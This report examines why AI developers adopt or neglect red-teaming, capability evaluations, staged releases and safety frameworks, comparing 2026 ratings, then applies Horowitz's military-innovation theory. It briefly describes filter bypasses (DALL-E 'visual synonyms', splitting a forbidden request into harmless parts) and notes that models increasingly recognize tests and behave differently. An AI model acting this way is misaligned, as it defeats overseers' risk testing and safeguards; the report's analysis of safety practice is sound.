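# Why some organizations adopt AI safety practices and others do not

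## What are AI safety practices, and what counts as adopting one?

An AI safety practice is a repeatable procedure meant to find or reduce the harm an AI model could do. These harms range from abusive images to help with building a biological weapon. The organizations that carry out such procedures, or decline to, are mostly companies that train general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, which write text and code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on their own. Organizations that train these models are usually called "developers".

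Four practices recur in developers' documents and in the rules governments have begun to write: red-teaming, dangerous-capability evaluations, staged deployment and safety frameworks. Some developers do all four, while others do one or two, or have only said that they will. Possible reasons for these differences include money, an organization's ability to change how it works, its leaders' beliefs and outside pressure. Weighing these reasons first requires a strict definition of each practice and of what counts as adopting it.

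### The four practices

Red-teaming means having people or programs attack a model to find harmful or unintended behavior. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, traces the term to American military simulations during the Cold War, in which the red team played the enemy. Security professionals borrowed the term for mock break-ins, and AI developers borrowed it from them. A security red team tries to get into a building or network as a real intruder would, but in AI the term often refers only to writing prompts that try to make a chatbot misbehave. Two developers who both report "red-teaming" may therefore have tested their models in quite different ways.

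*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) outlines how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has outside testers attack its models. Staff decide which risks worry them and recruit people with relevant expertise. The priorities included natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Staff also choose which version of the model to provide, since a raw version shows what the model can do and a finished one shows whether its safeguards hold. The testers record each attack, the model's response and how serious they think it is, and OpenAI turns some of the findings into repeatable automated tests.

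Red-teaming can change a developer's decision that a model's safeguards are good enough for release. Red-teamers working on DALL-E found that "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones, got sexually explicit pictures past the filters, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. A test that finds no flaws is less informative than one that does. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, warn that red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have little access or few resources. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise treats the practice as a small part of the tools needed for safety and security.

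A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for such abilities, lists the most common subjects as biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of its 2025 models, by running trials of how much it helped novices, measuring how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on a public set of biology questions.

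The hard part of an evaluation is elicitation, getting the model to show its full ability. Careless prompting can make a dangerous model look harmless. Bengio and colleagues note that models have also become more likely to recognize a test and behave differently during it. Evaluation overlaps with red-teaming, but evaluators mainly want to know how much harm a model could do at its full ability, while red-teamers want to know whether an attacker can bring about that harm despite the safeguards. Developers can use the results of an evaluation to decide which safeguards a model needs before its release. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

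In a staged deployment, a developer releases a model to a few users first and widens access as evidence grows that it is safe. The best-documented early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in four steps during 2019. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), came out in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. Four outside research groups studied the larger versions during the rollout, and OpenAI wrote in August that a partner's findings, or misuse of the version just released, could still change its plan.

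Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. But when Cornell researchers had people rate the credibility of its output out of 10, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72, and the largest 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the largest version, and added that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Delaying release also offered less protection by then than it had in February, because more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 and other organizations had released larger models.

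GPT-2 is an unusual example of staged release because OpenAI staged it mostly by model size and made every version open-weight. Anyone could download the trained parameters, so OpenAI could not undo a release. A developer that keeps the parameters on its own servers can stage access by user, from a few vetted testers to the general public, and can withdraw it if something goes wrong. The developer of an open-weight model has to take all its precautions before release.

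A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which test results trigger which safeguards. Most rules have an if-then form. Under the 2025 version of Meta's framework, for example, Meta does not release a model that reaches the "high" risk threshold and stops developing one that reaches "critical". A framework connects the other practices, because evaluations and red-teaming supply the evidence and restricted or staged access is one possible response. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

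Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. It sorts models into safety levels, loosely based on the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, and requires stricter protection at each level. Anthropic (2023) credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with originating the approach. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed what a good policy should specify: which abilities would make it unsafe to continue, what protection the present models need, how to test for early warnings, whether the developer would actually pause, and how outsiders could check. Developers revise these policies often, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. The policies are no longer purely voluntary, because the European Union and California now attach duties to them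 (Zhu, *Silent Revision*, 2026).

### The developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers, five of them American or American-owned. Outside experts grade the companies on safety.

OpenAI was founded in 2015 and keeps its strongest models closed, though it has released some open-weight models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it has not released the weights of its Claude models. Google DeepMind, which began in London in 2010 as DeepMind and belongs to Google, makes the closed Gemini models and the open-weight Gemma models. Meta, which started in 2004 as Facebook, became known in AI for its open-weight Llama models. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 (Fortune, 2026), and it has released the weights of some older versions of its Grok model. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI has been called SpaceXAI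 since July (Engadget, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). Most writing on AI safety still uses the old name.

Three of the nine developers are Chinese, and all have released open-weight models. Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the Alibaba group, was founded in 2009 and develops the Qwen models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in 2023. Z.ai began in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and still appears under that name in older lists. The ninth developer, Mistral, is a French company founded in 2023 that offers both open-weight and closed models.

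The index leaves out several developers that have published frameworks: Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Magic in the United States, Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

### From a promise to a changed decision

When a company says that it "does" red-teaming or "has" a safety framework, it may mean that it has promised the practice, published a policy about it, carried it out, or let the result delay or change a release. The example of a hypothetical model, Heron, will illustrate how much these differ.

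In May, while Heron is still in training, its developer's chief executive attends an international summit and signs a pledge to publish a framework for severe risks. Signing commits the company to very little work that month. Sixteen companies signed a pledge of this kind at a real summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI.

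Heron's developer does better by publishing its framework in January. Under one rule, if tests suggest that a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the company will not release it until outside red-teamers have tried and failed to extract that help. Outsiders can now hold the company to that rule, though nobody has yet tested Heron.

The tests begin in August, and how well a developer carries them out is a matter of degree. It can run an evaluation late, badly, or on the wrong version of the model. Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 review of the policy's first year. One round of evaluations had finished three days late, and some had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best, or having it reason step by step before answering. Anthropic judged that the resulting risk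 was minimal. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques are a more serious lapse, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, and then the if-then rule is never triggered.

Suppose Heron's testers do their job properly. They find that novices who use the model get much further in planning a weapon than novices who don't, and that a red-teamer can get past the filter by splitting one forbidden request into ten harmless-looking ones. Management can postpone the October 1 launch to repair the filter, open Heron to only a few vetted laboratories at first, or launch on schedule and report the findings in an appendix to the model's documentation. In all three cases, the developer can truthfully say that it promised, published and tested, but if it launches on schedule, the tests will have protected nobody.

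Anthropic made the same distinction in 2023. It committed not to deploy its higher-risk models if expert red-teamers found a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, and contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". Developers also differ on this in practice. xAI has published a framework with numerical thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure in it linking a breached threshold to a release decision, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

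A developer adopts a practice when it carries the practice out regularly and the result can change a decision. Announcing a practice without doing it, or doing it with no prospect that the result will matter, is adoption only on paper. The result doesn't have to change the decision. If Heron had passed every test, it would have launched on time and its developer would still have adopted the practice, just as OpenAI kept to its plan for GPT-2 after looking at the evidence. This makes adoption hard to observe, because an on-time launch looks the same from outside whether the model passed its tests or nobody read the results. The best evidence is a known case of delay or added safeguards. Without one, it helps if the developer wrote the rule down beforehand and gave someone the authority to enforce it.

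The steps also do not always come in order. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages four years before anyone had published a safety framework, and Ahmad and colleagues date the company's use of outside red-teamers to 2022. The lack of a published framework is therefore weak evidence that a developer does nothing about safety. Alibaba Cloud has not published one, but the Future of Life Institute credits it with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency toward misaligned behavior, meaning behavior at odds with what the developer intended.

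Even so, a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain why some developers haven't published a full safety framework. METR's *Published company policies* collects existing frameworks, supplies sample drafts, including one for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, and offers help to any developer that asks. OpenAI has described its red-teaming campaigns step by step. Chinese developers also have a domestic example in version 2.0 of a public risk-management framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI released in July 2026 and which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites. Yet that same month, the Future of Life Institute, which grades nine developers and ranks Anthropic highest and Mistral lowest, was still urging four of them (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) to publish a full framework. All four could have started from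 a competitor's text, so they probably don't lack knowledge of the practices.

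## How uneven is adoption in 2026?

Adoption is very uneven. The July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly comparison of leading developers, covered nine companies. Four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had reported detailed tests of what their newest models could do and had brought in outside testers before release. xAI had reported a more limited set of tests and no outside testing. For Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, the Institute found no dangerous-capability results, no outside testing and no safety framework.

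### The AI Safety Index

The Index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The Institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public sources such as research papers, test scores, news reports and the documentation that developers publish with their models. They also sent each company a 35-question survey.

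Seven researchers and governance experts then graded the companies in the domains that matched the reviewers' expertise. They used a fixed standard, so all nine companies could have earned an A. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, on a scale where an F is worth 0, a C is worth 2 and an A+ is worth 4.3.

| Developer | Overall score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
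|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F |

(The Institute's own text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place. A C+ starts at 2.3 and the grades round down, so the C in its table looks right.)

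The widest gap between neighbors is the 0.69 points between Google DeepMind and Meta. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 apart, which means nothing.

Since the winter edition, four companies' grades have fallen and only Meta's has risen. Some of these changes may come from the scoring, because the Institute added two indicators to the current-harms domain, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. xAI got an F in that domain, and reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to mass-produce sexual images of children and to "nudify" real people. For the first time, xAI also did not answer the survey. Its fall from a D to an F is therefore poor evidence that it cut back on testing.

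The overall ranking can also mislead about xAI. Only two of the six domains, risk assessment and safety frameworks, deal mainly with the practices at issue here, and xAI did slightly better in both than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It ranks below them overall largely because they each got a C- for current harms. xAI is a weak adopter of these practices, but it is ahead of four other companies.

### Who does what

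The Index's appendix is more useful than its grades, because it records what each company reported for a particular model.

| Developer and model | Dangerous-capability tests reported | Outside testing before release | Bug bounty for model behavior | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | One government institute | Yes, up to $35,000 | Yes |
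| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment | Five organizations, plus individual red-teamers | Yes, up to $25,000 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | Three organizations | Yes, up to $20,000 | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment | Eight organizations | Up to $30,000, scope unclear | Yes |
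| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, deception | None reported | No, ordinary software flaws only | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | None, by its own account | None found | No |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | None | None reported | None found | No |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None | None reported | None found | No |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None | None reported | None found | No |

The same entry in the second column can stand for very different amounts of work. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts red-team Claude Opus 4.7 and also gave the model long virology tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on questions about 52 laboratory protocols and compared its answers with those of 12 scientists with PhDs. xAI mostly ran Grok 4.1 on existing question sets. The results showed an increase in deception and manipulation, but xAI did not assign the model a risk level.

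When Meta tested Muse Spark without safeguards, the model reached the company's "high" risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Meta added protections, judged that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower", and released the model. This meets the definition of adoption because a test result determined what Meta had to do before the release. xAI's published documents don't show that its test results had any such effect.

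Z.ai's entry is blank, although the company did report that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic used CyberGym as one part of its judgment about how dangerous Claude Opus 4.7 could be to computer networks, but Z.ai published its score without any such judgment. A high score can be a selling point or a warning, so publishing one without assessing the risk does not count as evaluating a dangerous capability.

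The leading developers have gaps as well. None of the nine ran a human uplift trial on the model that the Index covers. Such a trial measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. Anthropic had run two on the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6. None of the nine reported hiring independent experts to check its own evaluations.

Outside testing before release varies even more. OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-5.5 to government testers in the United States and Britain and to three specialist organizations: Apollo Research (deception), SecureBio (biological risks) and Irregular (cybersecurity). Meta used the same three specialists and five other firms. Google DeepMind used Apollo and two other testers. Anthropic named only the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which tested the model's hacking ability and alignment. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic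 had a "minimal external footprint", although it has the best overall score.

The terms of this testing limit how much it can reveal. At both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the longest continuous access any tester had was two to three weeks. Both companies offer to pay testers, though they say payment never depends on the findings, and both have the final say over what their own model documentation reports about the results. Outside tests finished before staff began using the model widely at Meta, but only afterward at OpenAI.

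The same four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) also took part in a newer kind of outside assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers this pilot exercise on the risks from misaligned AI agents that developers use internally.

A bug bounty is a payment to outsiders who find and report flaws. Many software companies offer them for security holes, and some AI developers have extended them to the behavior of their models. Anthropic pays for a new "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, and OpenAI ran a two-month program in 2026 for jailbreaks on biological questions. xAI pays up to $20,000 for conventional security flaws but explicitly excludes model behavior and AI safety. Meta is hard to classify because the Index's summary says Meta's bounties cover catastrophic risks, while the appendix describes a program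 limited to privacy and security.

The table omits staged deployment because none of the Index's 37 indicators tracks it, so the Index doesn't show how often the nine developers stage their releases. Its introduction does describe one example. Anthropic's Mythos system could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and Anthropic waited until June 2026 to give the general public Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards.

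### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

More is known about safety frameworks because developers, by definition, publish them. The 2024 Seoul pledge required a framework to set, among other things, thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. As of METR's most recent count, in December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework.

The six that had published nothing were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai. Of the remaining two, IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had released a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. Counting only signatories makes the industry look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed.

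The three Chinese developers in the Index have signed a different set of safety commitments, written by a research institute under China's industry ministry. Signatories agree to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk fields and to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but they decide what those baselines contain. The reviewers gave the companies a little credit for signing, though one dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

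Even the twelve published frameworks vary widely in content. METR checked them for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. By its tally, only six contain all nine: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Cohere's has four. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, but only seven say the developer will try to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

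Developers also disagree about how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. xAI's framework covers events that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and one of Anthropic's two frameworks starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion. Google DeepMind gives no number. OpenAI requires safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, while xAI has no procedure that ties its thresholds to a release, so xAI's much lower threshold does not by itself show that it is more cautious than OpenAI.

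Having a framework is no guarantee that its promises will last, and by mid-2026 all four leading developers had weakened earlier pledges to pause.

### Where the ratings disagree

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, rates frameworks in much more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21%, Google DeepMind with 20%, Microsoft and Amazon with 18% each, xAI and Nvidia with 16% each, Magic with 11%, Naver with 10% and Cohere with 8%.

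These scores are low, but the standard is demanding. A company that copied the best provision any competitor had written for each criterion would score only 51%, though that is almost three times the median of 18%. The gap is largest for risk governance, which covers questions such as who makes decisions and who checks them. The best existing provisions in that area would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%.

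SaferAI and the Index agree that Anthropic and OpenAI lead. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the Index takes its framework indicators from SaferAI and uses much of the same evidence.

Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings, but the Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. AI Lab Watch, which scores developers on a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to having scored only the frameworks. Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments to risk modeling and post-release monitoring, while Google DeepMind's relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two ratings also count safety research and model documentation, where Google DeepMind is stronger.

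xAI's position changes even more. Its framework scores only four points below Google DeepMind's, yet in the Index xAI's overall score is less than a third of Google DeepMind's. Someone who read only the frameworks would think that the two companies were close. Some of the difference comes from the harms that Grok has caused, but some of it comes from what xAI did about its own promises. It committed in its framework to share evaluation results, for example, and then released Grok 4 without the usual documentation.

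G42's third place deserves some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses. The scores are also slightly dated, since they cover Anthropic's policy of May 2025, and both Anthropic and Meta issued substantially new frameworks in early 2026. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026.

### Disclosure is not the same as practice

All of these ratings depend on what companies choose to make public, so they measure both what a developer does and how much it discloses.

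The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a research center at Stanford University, is explicitly a measure of disclosure. Its first indicator covers how a developer acquired the data for its model. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic the point because the company listed its sources, including public web pages, paid contractors and users who had agreed to share their data. Choosing safer data would not have improved Anthropic's score. A transparency ranking and a safety ranking can therefore differ and both be correct.

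The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index tries to grade what companies do, at least in risk assessment, where the Institute says it looks for "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". But most of the evidence is still the companies' own documentation, which the Institute acknowledges it cannot verify. If DeepSeek thoroughly tested whether V4 could help with biological weapons and told nobody, it would get the same F as if it had run no tests.

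Stelling and colleagues face a similar problem with old evidence. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper, and they ask whether the company should get credit for the practice if its current framework does not mention it. The paper might describe a routine that Anthropic still follows or an experiment that it dropped years ago. The researchers decided to count only the framework. This treats every company alike, but it can underrate a developer that documents little of its good work and overrate one that ignores its own well-written policies.

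The survey was meant to fill such gaps, but only five companies answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond. All four are in the bottom half of the ranking, so the evidence is thinnest where the question of non-adoption matters most. Z.ai is an exception because it responded and confirmed that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. For the other three developers without published tests, the simplest explanation is that they did no such testing either, but they may have kept it secret.

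Secrecy could distort these results. A rough check is to remove the information-sharing domain, which rewards openness most directly, and average each company's letter grades in the other five. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta stay at the top in that order, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral stay at the bottom. This suggests that the broad split does not depend on points for transparency alone, though the check is only partial because the remaining grades also draw on public documents.

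Counting published frameworks also misses the rules that Chinese developers must follow. American companies tend to publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies work under a mixture of binding rules, technical standards and drafts that signal what the government will soon expect. Chinese law already requires security assessments before some AI services launch. In its winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute noted that domestic rules gave Chinese firms a stronger baseline of accountability on some indicators than Western firms had. But the Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses risks such as AI-assisted weapons, so compliance with the law does not replace the missing evaluations.

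The grades also depend a good deal on personal judgment. Reviewers could weigh the indicators within a domain however they liked. The Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed that a company was mediocre or were split between high and low grades. With at most seven reviewers per domain, small differences in the averages deserve little weight.

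Finally, the publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on the risks of AI. One of its indicators records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company can reject that call and still test its models carefully. The reviewers are formally independent, but some also hold strong public views. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor on the panel, called companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous".

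Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the Index's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). That may be a fair complaint about some of the 37 indicators, but it is a weak defense of publishing no dangerous-capability results, especially for a developer that releases open-weight models and cannot recall them. Mistral had also promised a safety framework in Seoul, and two years later it was still behind on that promise.

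## What do theories of military innovation say about who adopts?

Scholars of war face a puzzle much like the one that AI developers present. Some armed forces adopt a new way of fighting and others don't, even when everyone can see that it works. On the simplest theory, this should hardly ever happen. Kenneth Waltz, an influential scholar of international relations, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that no higher authority protects states, so a state that ignores a rival's better methods risks defeat. In his account, fear pushes states to copy whatever works, and their armed forces grow alike.

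History only partly fits this. In the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe could get railroads, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to project power quickly. Rival armies reorganized to do the same, as Waltz's theory predicts, but only after Prussia had shown them how.

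Most rivals have never caught up in carrier warfare. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. China had worked on it for two decades by 2018 and was only starting to become competent. Both countries had a motive to master it, and the purpose of carriers was no secret.

### Money and the ability to change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues for what he calls adoption-capacity theory: to adopt a military innovation, an organization needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the ability to make the internal changes the innovation requires. The theory covers major changes in how wars are fought, which often involve more than new equipment. With aircraft carriers, for example, the innovation is using the ship as a floating airfield that strikes on its own, and a navy can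 own a carrier without having learned to use it this way.

The process starts at what Horowitz calls the demonstration point, when a first mover shows the world what the innovation can do. For the atomic bomb, this was Hiroshima. Other states can then try to adopt the innovation, look for a way to counter it, ally with a state that has it, or stay neutral. The theory is mainly about which of those who might want an innovation can get it, though Horowitz accepts that threats, geography and domestic politics also affect what a state chooses.

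Financial intensity, the amount of money that adoption takes, depends mostly on the cost of each unit, and also on whether the technology has commercial uses. Railroads gave nineteenth-century armies a new way to mass troops. Merchants wanted railroads too, for fast shipping, and their money helped build dense networks around the world, so no army could keep an advantage in railroads for long. Stealth technology has only military uses, so a state that wants it has to pay for everything itself.

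Organizational capital, an organization's ability to change its tasks, staff and routines, is harder to measure. In business research it is roughly a company's stock-market value minus the value of its physical assets. Nobody can observe that difference directly in an army, so Horowitz looks for signs of organizational capital.

Horowitz looks for signs that an organization can adapt. One is how much of its budget it spends on experiments. Another is how broadly it understands its "critical task", the job it thinks it exists to do, which he judges from internal documents. An organization that confuses its goal with its usual method has trouble changing the method. The U.S. Army in Vietnam treated overwhelming firepower as its job, measured success by counting bodies, and found it hard to take up counterinsurgency. Horowitz expects the Marines to adapt more easily because they define their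 purpose more broadly.

Horowitz's remaining indicator is organizational age, an idea that comes from the economist Mancur Olson. As organizations get older, they accumulate people who can block decisions, many of whom owe their careers to the old way of working. For national militaries, Horowitz counts the years since a change of regime or defeat in a major war, since either can remove the old commanders and routines. A critical review in the Yale Review of International Studies, a student journal, suggests that an old organization may instead have lasted because it is good at change. Both explanations are plausible, and an organization's age alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

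Horowitz also has to measure how much organizational change an innovation demands. The book infers this from how much organizational capital the first mover had. This inference is shaky because the first mover may have been unusually flexible or just lucky, and neither would show that later adopters need the same flexibility. The reviewer warns of circular reasoning, in which a state's success is taken as proof that it had the capacity. Horowitz knew of this danger and, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), an article on terrorist groups, insists on measuring capacity as it stood just before the innovation appeared.

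Horowitz's 2018 article offers a better way to judge the demands, based on whether an innovation disrupts the critical task and whether it threatens the status of the people at the top. These criteria can distinguish between two innovations within a single organization, where age and overall wealth are the same. The U.S. military's Project Maven, a program to analyze drone video automatically, took nothing away from any high-status group, and Horowitz considers it comparatively easy to adopt. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, threatened established roles, and Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance for the military's decision not to fund its production.

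On this theory, an organization can successfully adopt an innovation only if it has enough money to pay for it and enough organizational capital to make the changes it requires. Expensive innovations tend to reinforce the existing balance of power, while cheap ones threaten the leading powers. Innovations that require a lot of organizational change give the first mover a longer lead. Together, these rules give the following predictions.

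| Money needed | Organizational change needed | Expected result | Case in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Slow spread to a few rich, adaptable states, and a long lead for the first mover | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Cost is the main barrier, and existing powers gain | Nuclear weapons |
| Medium | Medium | Between the extremes | Battlefleets |
| Low | High | Adaptable organizations adopt even if they are poor, and established ones struggle | Suicide bombing |
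| Low | Low | Fast spread, and the first mover's lead soon disappears | None |

Horowitz and Waltz both expect that when an innovation is cheap and easy to absorb, nearly everyone who wants it will have it. If many organizations still went without it, neither theory would explain why. None of the book's four cases involves such an innovation, so they don't test this prediction.

### Carriers, battlefleets and nuclear weapons

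The aircraft carrier is Horowitz's best example. To use one, a navy has to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft from it, and coordinate both with the rest of the fleet. In 1918 the British had the money and had already invented the carrier. They were also the best in the world with battleships, and their navy at first valued carriers mainly for launching aircraft to spot for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and went on to use the carrier as a mobile airfield.

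Most states never tried to build carriers. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review in the U.S. Air Force journal Strategic Studies Quarterly, quotes Horowitz's finding that most countries have much preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. This is a sensible choice for a country that wants to defend its coast and has no wish to fight across an ocean. A list of navies without carriers therefore includes both navies that tried and failed, such as the Soviet navy, and navies that had a cheaper alternative. Only the failed attempts are direct evidence about capacity.

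The results also depend on what counts as successful adoption. The student reviewer complains that Horowitz sets an extraordinarily high standard, something like a full American carrier group with its escorts, so France does not count as an adopter even though it operates the *Charles de Gaulle*. A graded measure would give France a high score. A strict yes-or-no measure may make adoption look rarer, and the barriers to it higher, than they are.

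Battlefleets, the large fleets of armored ships of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, required moderate amounts of both money and change. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much stronger than earlier ones that it made them obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany was behind at first, but Horowitz argues that it gained on Britain partly because it had no large, old fleet to rebuild or abandon. Britain, as the leader, had to change more than Germany did, although both were building the same kind of ship.

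Nuclear weapons cost enormous sums but required relatively little reorganization, because even a crude bomb gives a state great power without it having to redesign its armed forces. Horowitz expects cost to decide who gets them. He adds that the cost has fallen as information has spread and more scientists have gained experience, and that a state can pay over many years. Many states that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead.

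North Korea is hard to explain if a state's budget limits its capacity to adopt, as Horowitz holds, because it got the bomb with one of the poorest economies in the world. A reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies uses the case to argue that states can get an innovation if they want it enough. States typically spend between 1% and 10% of their national income on their militaries, so a determined government can raise far more money than an indifferent one with the same economy. The budget therefore depends partly on how much the government cares. In the reviewer's account, South Korea had less reason to want the bomb once it came under the American nuclear umbrella, and it dropped its nuclear program.

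### Suicide bombing and the 233 groups

There are too few navies and nuclear powers for much statistical analysis, so Horowitz used terrorist groups, which are more numerous, for his largest test. Suicide bombing costs a group little money but requires major changes in how it recruits and trains people and in what it asks of them. If the theory is right, young groups should adopt the tactic more readily than old ones, whatever their budgets.

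The data come from a register of 823 groups active between 1968 and 2006. Many existed in little more than name, so Horowitz kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Of these, 41 had adopted suicide bombing and 192 had not. He measured a group's age as the years from its founding to 2006, so the Provisional IRA, founded in 1969, was 37 and Hamas was 18.

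He then estimated how each factor changed the odds of adoption (the chance that a group adopts divided by the chance that it doesn't). When he considered age alone, each extra year cut the odds by about 6%. When he also included the group's motives, location and ties to Al Qaeda, each year cut the odds by about 5%, so a group 20 years older had less than half the odds. Nationalist motives made no significant difference, which counts against the political scientist Robert Pape's argument that foreign occupation drives groups to the tactic.

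The effect of age differed greatly between religious and other groups, though. For religious groups, the model's estimated probability of adoption was between 50% and 60% in the first five years, then fell to 27% at 15 years and 15% at 22. For other groups, it was at most 7.5% in the first five years, and the decline with age was too slight to be statistically significant. The overall result therefore depends on the religious groups.

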